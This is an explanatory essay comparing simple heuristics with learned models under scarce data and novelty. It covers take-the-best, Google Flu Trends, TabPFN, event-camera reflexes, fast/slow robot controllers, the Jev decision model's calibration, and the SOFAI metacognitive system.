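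Take-the-best succeeds on tiny samples even though they usually don't reveal which cues are best. With two to eight objects, the method was more likely to put all three of the best cues in the wrong place than to rank even one of them correctly. Ranking cues correctly also had little to do with accuracy, as the correlation between them never exceeded 0.2. Accuracy depended mainly on knowing which way each cue points, for example that more unemployment goes with more homelessness. With two training objects, the correlation between accuracy and the number of correct directions was between 0.6 and 0.7. Directions are also easier to learn than rankings. A learner gets a cue's direction right about 60% of the time from two objects, more than 70% from six and 80% from ten.

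The order of the cues matters, because minimalist does clearly worse than take-the-best. The correlations also come from the yes-or-no version of take-the-best, but the version that uses the original numbers won the contest. Katsikopoulos and colleagues admit they cannot fully explain why a method that relies on a single cue does so well.

People often know a cue's direction without any data. To measure how often, the researchers asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues from ten of the data sets, most of them on subjects the students had no experience of, such as house prices in Erie, Pennsylvania. The students were right 67% of the time, and the majority was right about 38 of the 51 cues. That is roughly what a learner would get from six to ten objects. The researchers then ran take-the-best with the students' directions, using the size of the majority to rank the cues:

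| Where take-the-best got its cue directions | All ten data sets | Seven "intuitive" ones | Three "counterintuitive" ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the objects | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| The majority of the students | 60% | 68% | 42% |
| One student (average) | 58% | 65% | 42% |

In seven data sets, common sense was as useful as half of the data. In the other three, on road accidents, fuel consumption and how long mammals sleep, it was worse than tossing a coin. The students assumed, for instance, that roads with lower speed limits have fewer accidents, but in the data they have more, probably because authorities set low limits on dangerous roads. The researchers sorted the data sets into the two groups after seeing how the students did, so the 68% for the seven overstates how well common sense works, and the 60% for all ten is the fairer figure. Someone relying on intuition in a new field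 doesn't know which group the field belongs to.

### Sixty-three data sets

Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculated how fast a learner can pick up a cue's direction. Suppose a cue is right in 80% of comparisons. After one comparison, the learner has an 80% chance of having the direction right. The probability that the next decision is correct is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, because a learner who reads the cue backwards is still right 20% of the time. Accuracy rises to 74% after three comparisons and 77% after five, close to the maximum of 80%. For any cue, a single comparison gives at least 83% of the accuracy possible with unlimited data. The calculation leaves out comparisons in which the options are equal on the cue or on the outcome, since these give no information about direction.

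They then ran the largest contest of this kind, on 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects. After learning from half of the objects, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

(Logistic regression fits a weight to each cue to predict the probability that the first option wins. The decision tree learns a branching series of questions.)

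With this much data, the choice of method hardly mattered, and even a rule with one cue came within 1.3 points of the best method. The differences were larger when the learner had seen only a few comparisons. Tallying was then generally the most accurate, by a substantial margin.

This seems to contradict the earlier contest, in which take-the-best won with three to ten objects. One reason is that Katsikopoulos and colleagues gave tallying only yes-or-no cues, while take-the-best could use the original numbers. The two studies also measured experience in different units. Şimşek and Buckmann counted comparisons and used each object in only one, so seven comparisons required 14 objects, whereas seven objects in the earlier study gave 21 overlapping comparisons. Tallying seems safer after a handful of comparisons and take-the-best after a few dozen, though the switching point varies with the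 data.

On the German cities data, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network, a decision tree and two methods that rely on remembered examples. Take-the-best equalled or beat them all when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but lost when trained on more. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compares a new version of the rule with logistic regression on four data sets. The rule did better on three. On the fourth, which covers cars' fuel economy, regression did better at every training size except the smallest.

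However, the regressions in these comparisons had no prior. Parpart and colleagues found that regression with a moderate prior beat both heuristics, so the heuristics' wins over regression without one are weak evidence of how they would do against a learner with good assumptions.

### Google Flu Trends

In a laboratory contest, the test cases come from the same data set as the training cases. Flu is a harder test for a learned model because it changes from year to year. In 2009 Google engineers announced a model that used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. They sifted 50 million search queries, chose 45 and added them up with fitted weights. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention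 (CDC).

Two series that rise and fall together can be highly correlated even when their values are far apart. For example, estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The 50 million queries also made it easy to overlook a shortage of data over time, since the training period covered only about four winters.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual season. Google then increased the number of search queries the model used to about 160. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google's engineers asked whether their model was too simple and revised it again in 2013 and 2014. Google shut it down in 2015.

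Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared the whole record of Google's model with a rule that needs no training and predicts that this week's share will equal last week's. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so the rule yields an estimate just before the week ends. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's model by 0.38. The gap did not shrink after Google first revised the model.

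The comparison uses the CDC's final figures, which slightly favours the rule because the agency often revises what it first publishes. In a footnote, the researchers repeat the test with the first-published figures, where these are still available. The rule's average error rises to 0.27 percentage points and Google's to 0.42. A regression that adjusts last week's figure with two fitted numbers does a little better than either, at 0.24. The actual share averaged about 1.9% in those weeks, so all these errors are considerable.

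The researchers give several reasons for the model's failure. It had learned that flu comes in winter, so its predictions were wrong during a summer outbreak. People also search for flu when it is in the news, even if they aren't ill. Last week's figure already reflects an unexpected outbreak, and curiosity about the news doesn't affect it much.

The economist Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains more precisely why the rule succeeds. Suppose the share stays around 2%, with random weekly variation of 0.2 points, then jumps to 5% and stays there. A forecaster who always predicts the old average is typically wrong by 0.2 points before the jump and by 3 points every week after it, until somebody corrects the model. A forecaster who repeats last week's figure is typically wrong by 0.28 points in normal weeks, because last week's random variation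 adds to this week's, but makes the large error only once, in the week of the jump.

Castle attributes the rule's success to its ability to adapt, not to its simplicity. Always predicting the old average is just as simple, and it would have been useless in 2009. A complex model can also adapt if it is designed to. The rule beat one poor model, but that doesn't make it the best forecast. Castle cites research by Jurgen Doornik, who found that searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped to predict flu visits, as did an unusually high level of flu at Thanksgiving. The rule also fails badly when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, it predicts half the true number every time.

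Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, add that the test covered only one disease in one country, that the rule doesn't indicate how uncertain its forecast is, and that the researchers criticized standard epidemic models without testing the rule against one. They point out that in flu forecasting competitions, averages of several models have done better than the individual models.

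Other cases that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite partly answer the first complaint. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a statistical model fitted to the customers' past purchases misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online CD retailer, the two methods tied. Recent events seem to be a good guide in many changing situations, although the managers' nine-month cutoff came from long experience with their own customers.

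### A network that learns its prior

If heuristics beat regression because regression has no prior, the obvious remedy is a model with a good prior. Researchers have since built neural networks that learn a prior by training on artificial data. The best known is TabPFN, a "tabular foundation model", meaning a network that its makers train once and anyone can then use on new tables of data.

TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. To make each table, a computer invents a small causal system at random, in which some variables influence others through randomly chosen formulas, with some noise added. The computer generates a table from this system, makes one column the outcome, and hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network predicts the hidden values from the rest of the table, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce its errors. Because no two tables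 come from the same system, the network has to learn how to work out a relationship from examples instead of memorizing any one relationship.

In the language of probability, let φ stand for a possible causal system, D for the rows whose outcomes are known, and y for the unknown outcome of a new row x. The ideal prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

which averages the predictions of all possible systems, giving more weight to those that fit the known rows. Calculating this for each new table would take far too long. The network learns to approximate the answer directly, and the collection of invented systems serves as its prior. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that the first version came to favour simple causal explanations, a preference that the usual tree-based methods did not share.

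TabPFN's weights stay fixed when a user supplies a real table. The network processes the known and unknown rows together and makes all its predictions in a single pass. It can answer quickly and learn from few examples only because of an enormous amount of training beforehand. Binz and colleagues trained their network on the same principle, but with much simpler tasks and a penalty on complexity that pushed it towards heuristics. TabPFN has no such penalty, so it can weigh every cue.

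The first version of TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 rows. Prior Labs (2025), the company behind the later versions, reported that TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost on every small or medium-sized classification data set in its tests when both programs used their default settings. XGBoost is a popular form of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version that can handle a million rows and was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, or units, of artificial data. On TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 real data sets, it won about 80% of its comparisons with the three leading boosting programs, even though the testers had tuned those programs to each data set and combined several versions of each.

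Tabular foundation models have progressed quickly. The Mindful Modeler blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* says that as late as December 2025 it was sensible to use these networks only on very small data sets. TabPFN-3 already has newer rivals and a successor.

### How much the learned prior is worth

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, measured how the advantage depends on the amount of data. They tested the networks on predicting which borrowers will default and what share of a loan the bank loses when one does. For defaults they report the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. The AUC therefore measures success at paired comparisons, like those in the heuristics contests, and guessing scores 0.5. For losses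 they report R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. CatBoost is another gradient boosting program, used here with its default settings.

| Task | Rows | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (AUC) | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Defaults (AUC) | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | – |
| Losses (R²) | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
| Losses (R²) | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.550 | – |

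(The row counts include the rows held back for testing.)

The learned prior helped most when data were scarce, as the theory predicts. Its advantage in predicting losses was very large with 130 rows. For defaults, TabPFN-3 ranked about 70 pairs in 100 correctly with 750 rows, against 67 for plain logistic regression, a modest gain but useful to a bank. With fewer rows, the results for defaults were too noisy to show a clear winner. The researchers made their small samples by cutting down large data sets, and a bank's naturally small portfolios may behave differently.

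*When Data Is Scarce*, by van Leeuwen and van Erp, concentrated on tables with fewer than 500 rows, and there too the networks beat traditional regression and trees. On artificial tasks, the networks also competed well with statistical models that had the correct form and a strong, accurate prior. This is good support for Parpart and colleagues, because it suggests that a network can learn through practice much of what an expert would otherwise have to build into the model by hand. But regression can still be close behind on easy tables. In a comparison by the technology site AIMultiple, the best network had an average AUC of 93.7% on purely numerical tables of up to 1,000 rows, and logistic regression had 91.2%.

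A model with a learned prior can also rank cases well but get their probabilities wrong. In all 14 data sets on defaults, TabPFN-3 predicted fewer defaults than occurred, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. This error doesn't matter to a bank that only wants to rank applicants, but it does to one that has to set money aside for losses. Baesens and colleagues don't know whether the error comes from the artificial training data or from some other part of the system. They call for tests that would warn users when a real table is unlike anything in the network's training.

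### New hospitals, later years

Most benchmarks choose their test rows at random from the same table as the training rows. This is fair if new cases will resemble the old ones, but often they won't. A hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients, and a bank wants predictions about next year's borrowers. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors also work on TabPFN, tests 11 methods on 142 data sets and chooses the test rows to match the intended use. (IID means "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption that all cases are separate draws from one unchanging source.) In some data sets, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. In others, they come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that the training rows don't include.

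The networks did best on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and on randomly chosen test rows. They were also competitive on later periods for tables with no more than 100,000 rows. But tuned versions of the older methods beat them on unfamiliar groups and on very large tables. When the researchers separated the effects of size, time, grouping and other features, only grouping and size made a clear difference.

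The result for unfamiliar groups matters more for judging responses to new situations. TabPFN's practice tasks mostly drew the known and the hidden rows from the same invented system, so it had little practice in applying what it learned from one hospital to another that works somewhat differently. This probably explains part of its weakness, but the experiment may also exaggerate that weakness. The researchers removed the labels that show which group each row belongs to, and TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they left the data unchanged.

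Prior Labs had already broadened its training data by the time of that test. For TabPFN-3, it added artificial tables that change over time and others whose hidden rows lie outside the range of the known ones. This is the anticipate-and-train strategy that Lehman and colleagues describe, and it can work well for kinds of novelty that somebody anticipates. However, unfamiliar groups were still a weakness when the analysis in *Beyond IID* included TabPFN-3.

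### How much of the network is needed

TabPFN-3 and its rivals convert the table into lists of numbers, then pass these through 12 to 24 similar layers, or blocks. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested whether all those blocks are necessary. In eight networks, they replaced a run of blocks with a single linear formula, fitted to match the blocks' output as closely as possible. On 171 classification data sets, replacing half of the blocks typically lowered the AUC by at most 0.002. TabPFN-3 kept nearly all its accuracy with only one block left.

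When the researchers removed blocks without putting the linear formula in their place, most of the networks did no better than guessing, so the blocks do contribute to the predictions. But a linear formula can imitate most of what they do. Depth mattered most on a puzzle called monks-2, in which the right answer follows from a logical rule about several features together. With one block left, six of the networks lost an average of 0.128 AUC on this puzzle.

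This finding concerns how many steps TabPFN-3 needs to reach an answer, and is only weak evidence of how much information it uses. The network's remaining parts still hold millions of numbers learned in training and still combine all the columns of the table, so a simple rule wouldn't necessarily do as well. A defender of heuristics might still take the finding as evidence that most real tables contain only simple patterns, and Şimşek and Buckmann's results for a single cue also suggest this.

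### A contest nobody has held

No published study seems to compare TabPFN with take-the-best or tallying. *Beyond IID* includes neither heuristic and excludes tables with fewer than 100 training rows, whereas the heuristics did best with ten objects or fewer. With half of the data, take-the-best was within half a point of logistic regression on Şimşek and Buckmann's data sets, and TabPFN-3 was about three points better than logistic regression on 750 loans. TabPFN therefore seems likely to do modestly better than take-the-best with a few hundred cases, but this is only a rough guess because the two results come from different data sets, sample sizes and measures.

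With five cases, the outcome is much harder to guess and would depend on what each side is allowed to know beforehand. A person who has never seen figures on homelessness still expects it to rise with unemployment. The standard TabPFN-3 is given the unemployment figures with no indication of what they measure, so it has to infer the direction of the relationship from the five cases. Its prior is about the forms that relationships usually take. The students in Berlin had a prior about the actual world, which was right for three in four cues and badly wrong about speed limits. A language model that could read the column headings might have both kinds of prior.

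## Machines built to respond fast or learn from few examples

TabPFN gets its prior from training on millions of synthetic tables. Other systems get theirs from an engineer's design, from training on simulated tasks, or from a larger and slower model. Some combine a fast system with a slow one. Each can be judged on its speed, how much data it needs, how well it handles new cases, and how well it detects when its own answers are unreliable.

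### Reflexes designed in

Locusts have a large neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, that fires faster and faster as something approaches on a collision course. Claire Rind and David Bramwell published a computer model of the circuit behind it in 1996, and roboticists soon copied it. The circuit works like this:

1. Each point in the image produces a signal when its brightness changes.
2. The signal goes straight to a summing layer, while a delayed copy spreads sideways and suppresses neighbouring points.
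3. A slow edge keeps running into points that are already suppressed. The edges of an approaching object spread outwards ever faster, so they outrun the suppression and the total rises.
4. If the whole image changes at once, as it does when the robot turns, a separate signal silences the detector.

Fabrizio Gabbiani, Gilles Laurent and colleagues later found that the neuron's firing rate roughly follows

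θ′ · e^(−αθ)

where θ is the angle the object fills, θ′ is the speed at which that angle grows, and α is a constant. For an object of half-width l that approaches head-on at a steady speed, this product peaks when the object is a distance αl away, however fast it is moving. With α = 5, a typical value for a locust, the peak comes at 50 centimetres for a ball 20 centimetres across and at 4.5 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 4.5 metres in about 0.14 seconds, so a detector tuned like a locust's would be useless on a motorway. Engineers can make it respond to smaller angles, but then more harmless objects will set it off, which is the trade-off that Trimmer and colleagues modelled for a grazing animal.

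Qinbing Fu, Shigang Yue and colleagues have since modelled a second locust neuron. Like Yilmaz and Meister's mice, this neuron responds mainly to dark objects against a light background.

An ordinary camera that takes 30 pictures a second can miss a change for up to 33 milliseconds, which slows such reflexes. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and signals a change in brightness within microseconds. In 2020 Davide Falanga, Kevin Kleber and Davide Scaramuzza put event cameras on a drone that dodged balls thrown at it. Its computer collected a few milliseconds of signals, used motion sensors to filter out changes caused by the drone's own rotation, and treated what remained as moving objects. It then steered the drone as if each approaching object were pushing it away. The processing took 3.5 milliseconds, and the drone could avoid objects approaching at up to 10 metres per second.

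A ball thrown at that speed from 3 metres away arrives in 0.3 seconds. A drone that starts accelerating sideways at 10 m/s² after 3.5 milliseconds of processing will have moved 44 centimetres by then. If the processing took a tenth of a second, the drone would have moved only 20 centimetres.

Event cameras have since spread to other machines. In 2023 Benedek Forrai and colleagues had a four-legged robot catch balls thrown at up to 15 metres per second, with 83% success. In 2024 Daniel Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary 20-frame-per-second camera to detect road users as quickly as a 5,000-frame-per-second camera would. Learned networks are also replacing hand-written rules. An early example, EVDodgeNet (2020), enabled a drone to dodge 70% of thrown objects, including some with unfamiliar shapes.

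These reflexes need no data from the situation and work on objects nobody planned for, because they depend on a very broad description of danger that the designer has to choose beforehand. They resemble the gaze heuristic in this way. But a drone with such a reflex would dodge a balloon as quickly as a brick, because nothing in the circuit indicates that the balloon is harmless.

### Learning to learn

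Meta-learning leaves more of that work to practice. It uses two loops. In the inner loop, a network tackles one task. Its weights w stay fixed, but it has a memory m, which it updates after each step:

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, what it saw, what it did, what reward it got; w)

The outer loop adjusts w to raise the network's average total reward over many tasks. Because the tasks differ, no fixed behaviour does well, so training favours weights that make good use of memory. The outer loop may take months of computing, while the inner loop may need only a few attempts.

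Suppose that in every practice task exactly one of two levers pays out. The outer loop will produce a network that tries one lever and switches if nothing happens, so it makes at most one mistake on any new pair. If it is then given a pair that must be pulled together, the same rule will keep it switching between them, and it won't learn to pull both.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), applied this approach in a simulated three-dimensional world. It practised on tasks from a huge collection, many with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The training procedure kept choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. On tasks held back from training, AdA tried things out, remembered the results and improved over a handful of attempts, at about the pace of human players. These tasks were new to the agent, but they came from the same generator as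 its practice tasks, so its training had already exposed it to similar ones.

In LocoFormer (2025), a close successor that works on real robots, Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained one controller on many different randomly generated simulated bodies and gave it a memory long enough to span several attempts. The controller could control legged and wheeled robots it had never been trained on, and it coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell during the first attempts and did better in later ones, which is acceptable only if the robot can fall without serious consequences.

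Learning from few examples can also be slow. *Reasoning in machine vision* (Saeed, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a fast network outlines objects in images, and a second network, trained on many such tasks, scores how much an outline looks like one drawn by a person. For a new kind of object, the researchers adapt both networks with 4 to 16 labelled examples. Two more networks then compete to improve each outline. The scoring network selects the better proposal, and the process repeats until the score stops rising.

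After training on the digits 0 to 5 and being given four examples of each digit from 6 to 9, the system outlined the new digits in noisy images about as well as a standard network trained on 6,000 examples of each. It also outlined tumours on medical scans after training on healthy anatomy. It beat the best earlier methods by 20.7 percentage points for prostate cancer and by 2 to 6 points for liver, pancreatic and colon cancer, with no clear difference for kidney cancer. This is strong evidence that slow refinement can partly make up for scarce data. But the refinement can only be as good as the judge, which has also had very few examples of the new object.

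### Robots with a slow and a fast network

A household robot has to understand a request such as "put the cup away" and also correct its grip many times a second. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text from the internet, can understand the request but is too slow to control the grip. Several companies therefore connect such a model to a smaller network that controls the motors.

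The robot maker Figure introduced Helix, a control system with two neural networks, in February 2025. The slower one, a model with 7 billion parameters, processes the scene 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the request and the situation into a list of numbers. The faster one, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with new camera images and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 times for every update from the slow model. If a cup slips, the fast network can tighten the grip at once, but if the cup turns out to be full, the robot may have to wait for an update from the slow model. Helix 02 (January 2026) added a third network, which runs 1,000 times a second and controls balance and whole-body movement.

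NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (March 2025) has a similar structure, with parts that update 10 and 120 times a second. A robot's reaction time is longer than the time between updates, because it also includes delays from the camera, the computing and the motors.

Published results on unfamiliar objects are encouraging but limited. Figure reported that its robots had picked up thousands of household items they had not encountered before, but gave no success rate. NVIDIA published success rates for its next version, GR00T N1.5. After training on about 1,000 demonstrations, a humanoid robot picked up and placed familiar objects in about 99% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 84%. In March 2026 NVIDIA announced GR00T N2, which predicts upcoming video as well as actions. The company says GR00T N2 succeeds at new tasks in new surroundings more than twice as often as leading models of the older type.

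Physical Intelligence, a competitor, ran the best-known test in unfamiliar homes. Its π0.5 model (2025) cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company varied the number of training locations and found that, with about 100, the model performed nearly as well in new homes as one trained in those same homes. That is not many locations, given how much homes vary. But the model had also been trained on internet data, which contains a great deal about cups, drawers, beds and kitchens, so these settings were hardly new to it.

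### System One decision models

Much software needs quick decisions about text, such as which department should handle a complaint. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model made only for such decisions. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), calls it the first "System One model", after Kahneman's fast system. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) prefers the name "decision model", which has the advantage of implying nothing about psychology.

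Jev never writes text. A program sends it a description of a situation and one or more questions, which can be of three types:

- a choice between up to 255 options
- a score on a scale with 2 to 10 described levels
- a yes-or-no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul", short for Bernoulli, as in the Bernoulli distribution

Jev answers all the questions in a single pass through its network, returning a probability for every possible answer to each one. A chatbot produces its reply one token, or piece of a word, at a time, so an answer of 50 tokens takes 50 passes.

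TypeSafe trains Jev by a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the goal is that answers with a stated probability of 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. The company has not published the full method, but Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports that it uses "proper scoring rules", which reward honest probabilities. One such rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If "yes" is right in a share q of similar cases, the average penalty is

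q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. With q = 0.8, a model that always outputs 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, while one that always outputs 100% has 0.20. If training rewarded only right answers, both would score the same.

The rule rewards honest probabilities on the training questions, but it can't ensure that the probabilities stay accurate on other kinds of question. Even where they do, calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out.

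Several open models copy Jev's interface, and some get their prior knowledge directly from larger models. THX-01 was trained on examples labeled by larger models, and its makers report that it answers in about 10 milliseconds. Kev is a family of models adapted from ordinary text-generating ones. The origin of Jev's knowledge is less clear, because TypeSafe has not disclosed the model's size or training data.

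### How fast, and how reliable

Almeida gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading chatbots, and says it can be 40 to 200 times faster for the same quality. Independent timings support Jev's response time more strongly than the comparison. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured an average of 0.36 seconds over 346,009 requests, which cost less than $10 in total. In a test reported in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), Jev sorted one customer's complaint about failed payments in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast chatbot, took 1.38 seconds, about three times as long. The much larger gaps Almeida reports presumably involve chatbots that reason at length before answering.

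Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public data sets without giving it any examples. It judged whether film reviews were favourable with about 96% accuracy, and did better than Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that also answers in one step, on 27 of the 37. Its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were also good. When the researchers grouped answers by stated probability, each group's average typically differed from the share that was right by less than 3 percentage points. On a data set of 77 kinds of banking query, Jev was right 80% of the time overall, but 96% of the time on the half of the queries where it was most confident. A company could let Jev handle that half and pass the rest to people.

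Jev's probabilities were least reliable where it was least accurate, and they were usually too high in those cases. In a reading test, accuracy was 97% in English but 37% in Nigerian Fulfulde, where guessing would give 25%. On a reasoning test mostly in African languages, the calibration gap grew to 16.5 points. Languages with little written material are probably rare in Jev's training data, so its probabilities seem to become less reliable on the inputs where users need them most.

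High scores on public tests may also be partly due to memorization. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Jev scored higher in subjects that require calculation (94%) than in the others (91%), although it cannot write out calculations. Both open models scored lower in those subjects. Deußer and colleagues consider earlier exposure to the questions the most plausible explanation, but they couldn't confirm it.

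To avoid this problem, *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated cases whose right answers follow from a stated rule. In one task, a support request gets a basic urgency level, plus one if the customer is angry and one if the customer has an enterprise account. A request from an angry enterprise customer who wants an email address changed but can still log in gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Jev applied this rule much better than the open decision models, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across different wordings of the same rule. A person who understood the rule would hardly notice the rewording.

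The researchers then removed the line giving the type of account, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. The correct probability was then about 50% for each, but Jev assigned an average of 89% to a single level. When the researchers left the right option off the list, Jev chose "none of the above" only about half the time it was offered, and was nearly as confident as usual when it wasn't. The larger Kev models handled both situations better, though they were slower and less accurate at applying the rule.

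In ordinary cases, however, Sharma and colleagues found that Jev was too cautious, with stated probabilities that were too low on all their main questions. Deußer and colleagues found them too high on 20 of 22 multiple-choice data sets. Each result may well be right for its own questions, so a user can't apply one correction everywhere.

Such errors matter when a program acts on the probabilities. Suppose a missed phishing email is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. By Nesse's smoke detector reasoning, the program should flag any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being phishing. This rule depends on accurate probabilities, and Jev gave nearly all the genuine messages a probability above 4.8%. The rule therefore flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were genuine. Following Jev's most probable answer would have worked far better.

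Jev also struggles when one decision leads to the next. Deußer and colleagues had it choose every move in several text-based games. It picked the best action in 90% of blackjack decisions, but completed only 35% of a set of household tasks, while Qwen completed 54.5%. Jev often repeated actions that had done nothing. On a simulated frozen lake, where the player may slip into a hole, it almost never moved away from the goal to reach safer ice, much like Dubey's players who ran straight to the princess.

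### Choosing between fast and slow

One remedy is to keep a slow solver in reserve. In 2020, a group of researchers proposed Kahneman's theory as a guide for AI, and some of them later built a system called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". Its fast solver, which relies on past experience, always answers first. A supervising module then decides whether to accept that answer or call a slow solver.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested SOFAI on grids in which an agent has to find its way to an unknown goal. Every move costs 4 points, every forbidden square or move costs 50, and reaching the goal earns 10. The fast solver picks the move that has led to the best results so far, and moves at random on squares it doesn't know. The slow solver weighs two aims, avoiding penalties and finding a short path, and switches its attention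 between them until one move is clearly ahead. For each move, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's stated confidence or its past share of penalty-free moves, whichever is lower.
2. It accepts the fast move if this trust exceeds a "risk aversion" setting and the path so far has scored about as well as usual.
3. Otherwise, it divides the time the slow solver is likely to need by the time left. If the result is above 1, there isn't enough time, and it accepts the fast move.
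4. It occasionally picks a solver by tossing a coin, to keep learning about both.
5. In all other cases, it calls the slow solver if the expected gain in score, put on a comparable scale, is at least as large as the time ratio from step 3.

Suppose the slow solver needs 20 milliseconds and is expected to improve the result by 0.3. With 100 milliseconds left, it would use 0.2 of the remaining time, which is less than the expected gain, so the supervisor calls it. With 25 milliseconds left, it would use 0.8, so the supervisor keeps the fast move. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the supervisor also reviews its past choices. After every 25 paths, it reworks the most recent fifth of its paths with the slow solver alone, and it calls that solver more readily if the solver would have done better.

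Under the printed rule for step 2, a path fails if it scores below 0.95 times the average. But scores in this grid are nearly always negative. If the average is −100, the cutoff is −95, so a path scoring −98 would fail despite being better than average. Lowering the 0.95 should therefore bring in the slow solver more often. In the researchers' tests it did so less often, which suggests that their program differs from the printed rule.

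The main results come from ten grids with 500 paths each. The same paper includes a second set of runs on a newer computer, also with four forbidden moves per grid. With a fast solver that always picks its most promising move, the averages were:

| | Time (ms) | Score | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs: fast solver alone | 26 | −622 | 22 |
| Main runs: slow solver alone | 236 | −208 | 11 |
| Main runs: SOFAI | 100 | −156 | 16 |
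| Second runs: fast solver alone | 13 | −1,234 | 45 |
| Second runs: slow solver alone | 101 | −158 | 10 |
| Second runs: SOFAI | 57 | −211 | 42 |

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues conclude from the main runs that SOFAI makes better decisions than either solver alone, in less time than the slow one. The second set of runs supports only the claim about time. In those runs, SOFAI incurred fewer penalties than the slow solver, but it traveled about four times as far and scored worse overall.

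In other respects, SOFAI behaved more as its designers had hoped. It relied mainly on the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience. Raising the risk aversion setting from 0 to 1 increased its use of the slow solver from 22% to 34% of moves and nearly halved the number of penalties. But the experiment doesn't test a first response to something new, because neither solver faced an unfamiliar grid unprepared. The slow one took its estimates of each move from an earlier round of trial and error on the same grid.

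### When the fast answer can be checked

The supervisor's job is easier if it can check the fast answer instead of estimating its quality. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, built a system of this kind that plans paths around obstacles for a simulated robot. A neural network proposes a complete path, and the system accepts it only if the path reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise it calls a conventional planner. They tested it on 3,000 layouts of six types, with two different planners in reserve:

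| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s |
| Thorough planner alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s |
| Network, then thorough planner | 85.1% | 4.98 s |
| Quick planner alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s |
| Network, then quick planner | 84.1% | 0.98 s |

A network that is right only a third of the time can thus be safe to use if something catches its mistakes. If the network takes time t₁, the planner takes t₂, and the system accepts a share a of the network's paths, the average time is t₁ + (1 − a)t₂. The network therefore saves time over using the planner alone only if a exceeds t₁/t₂, which is 4% for the thorough planner and 35% for the quick one.

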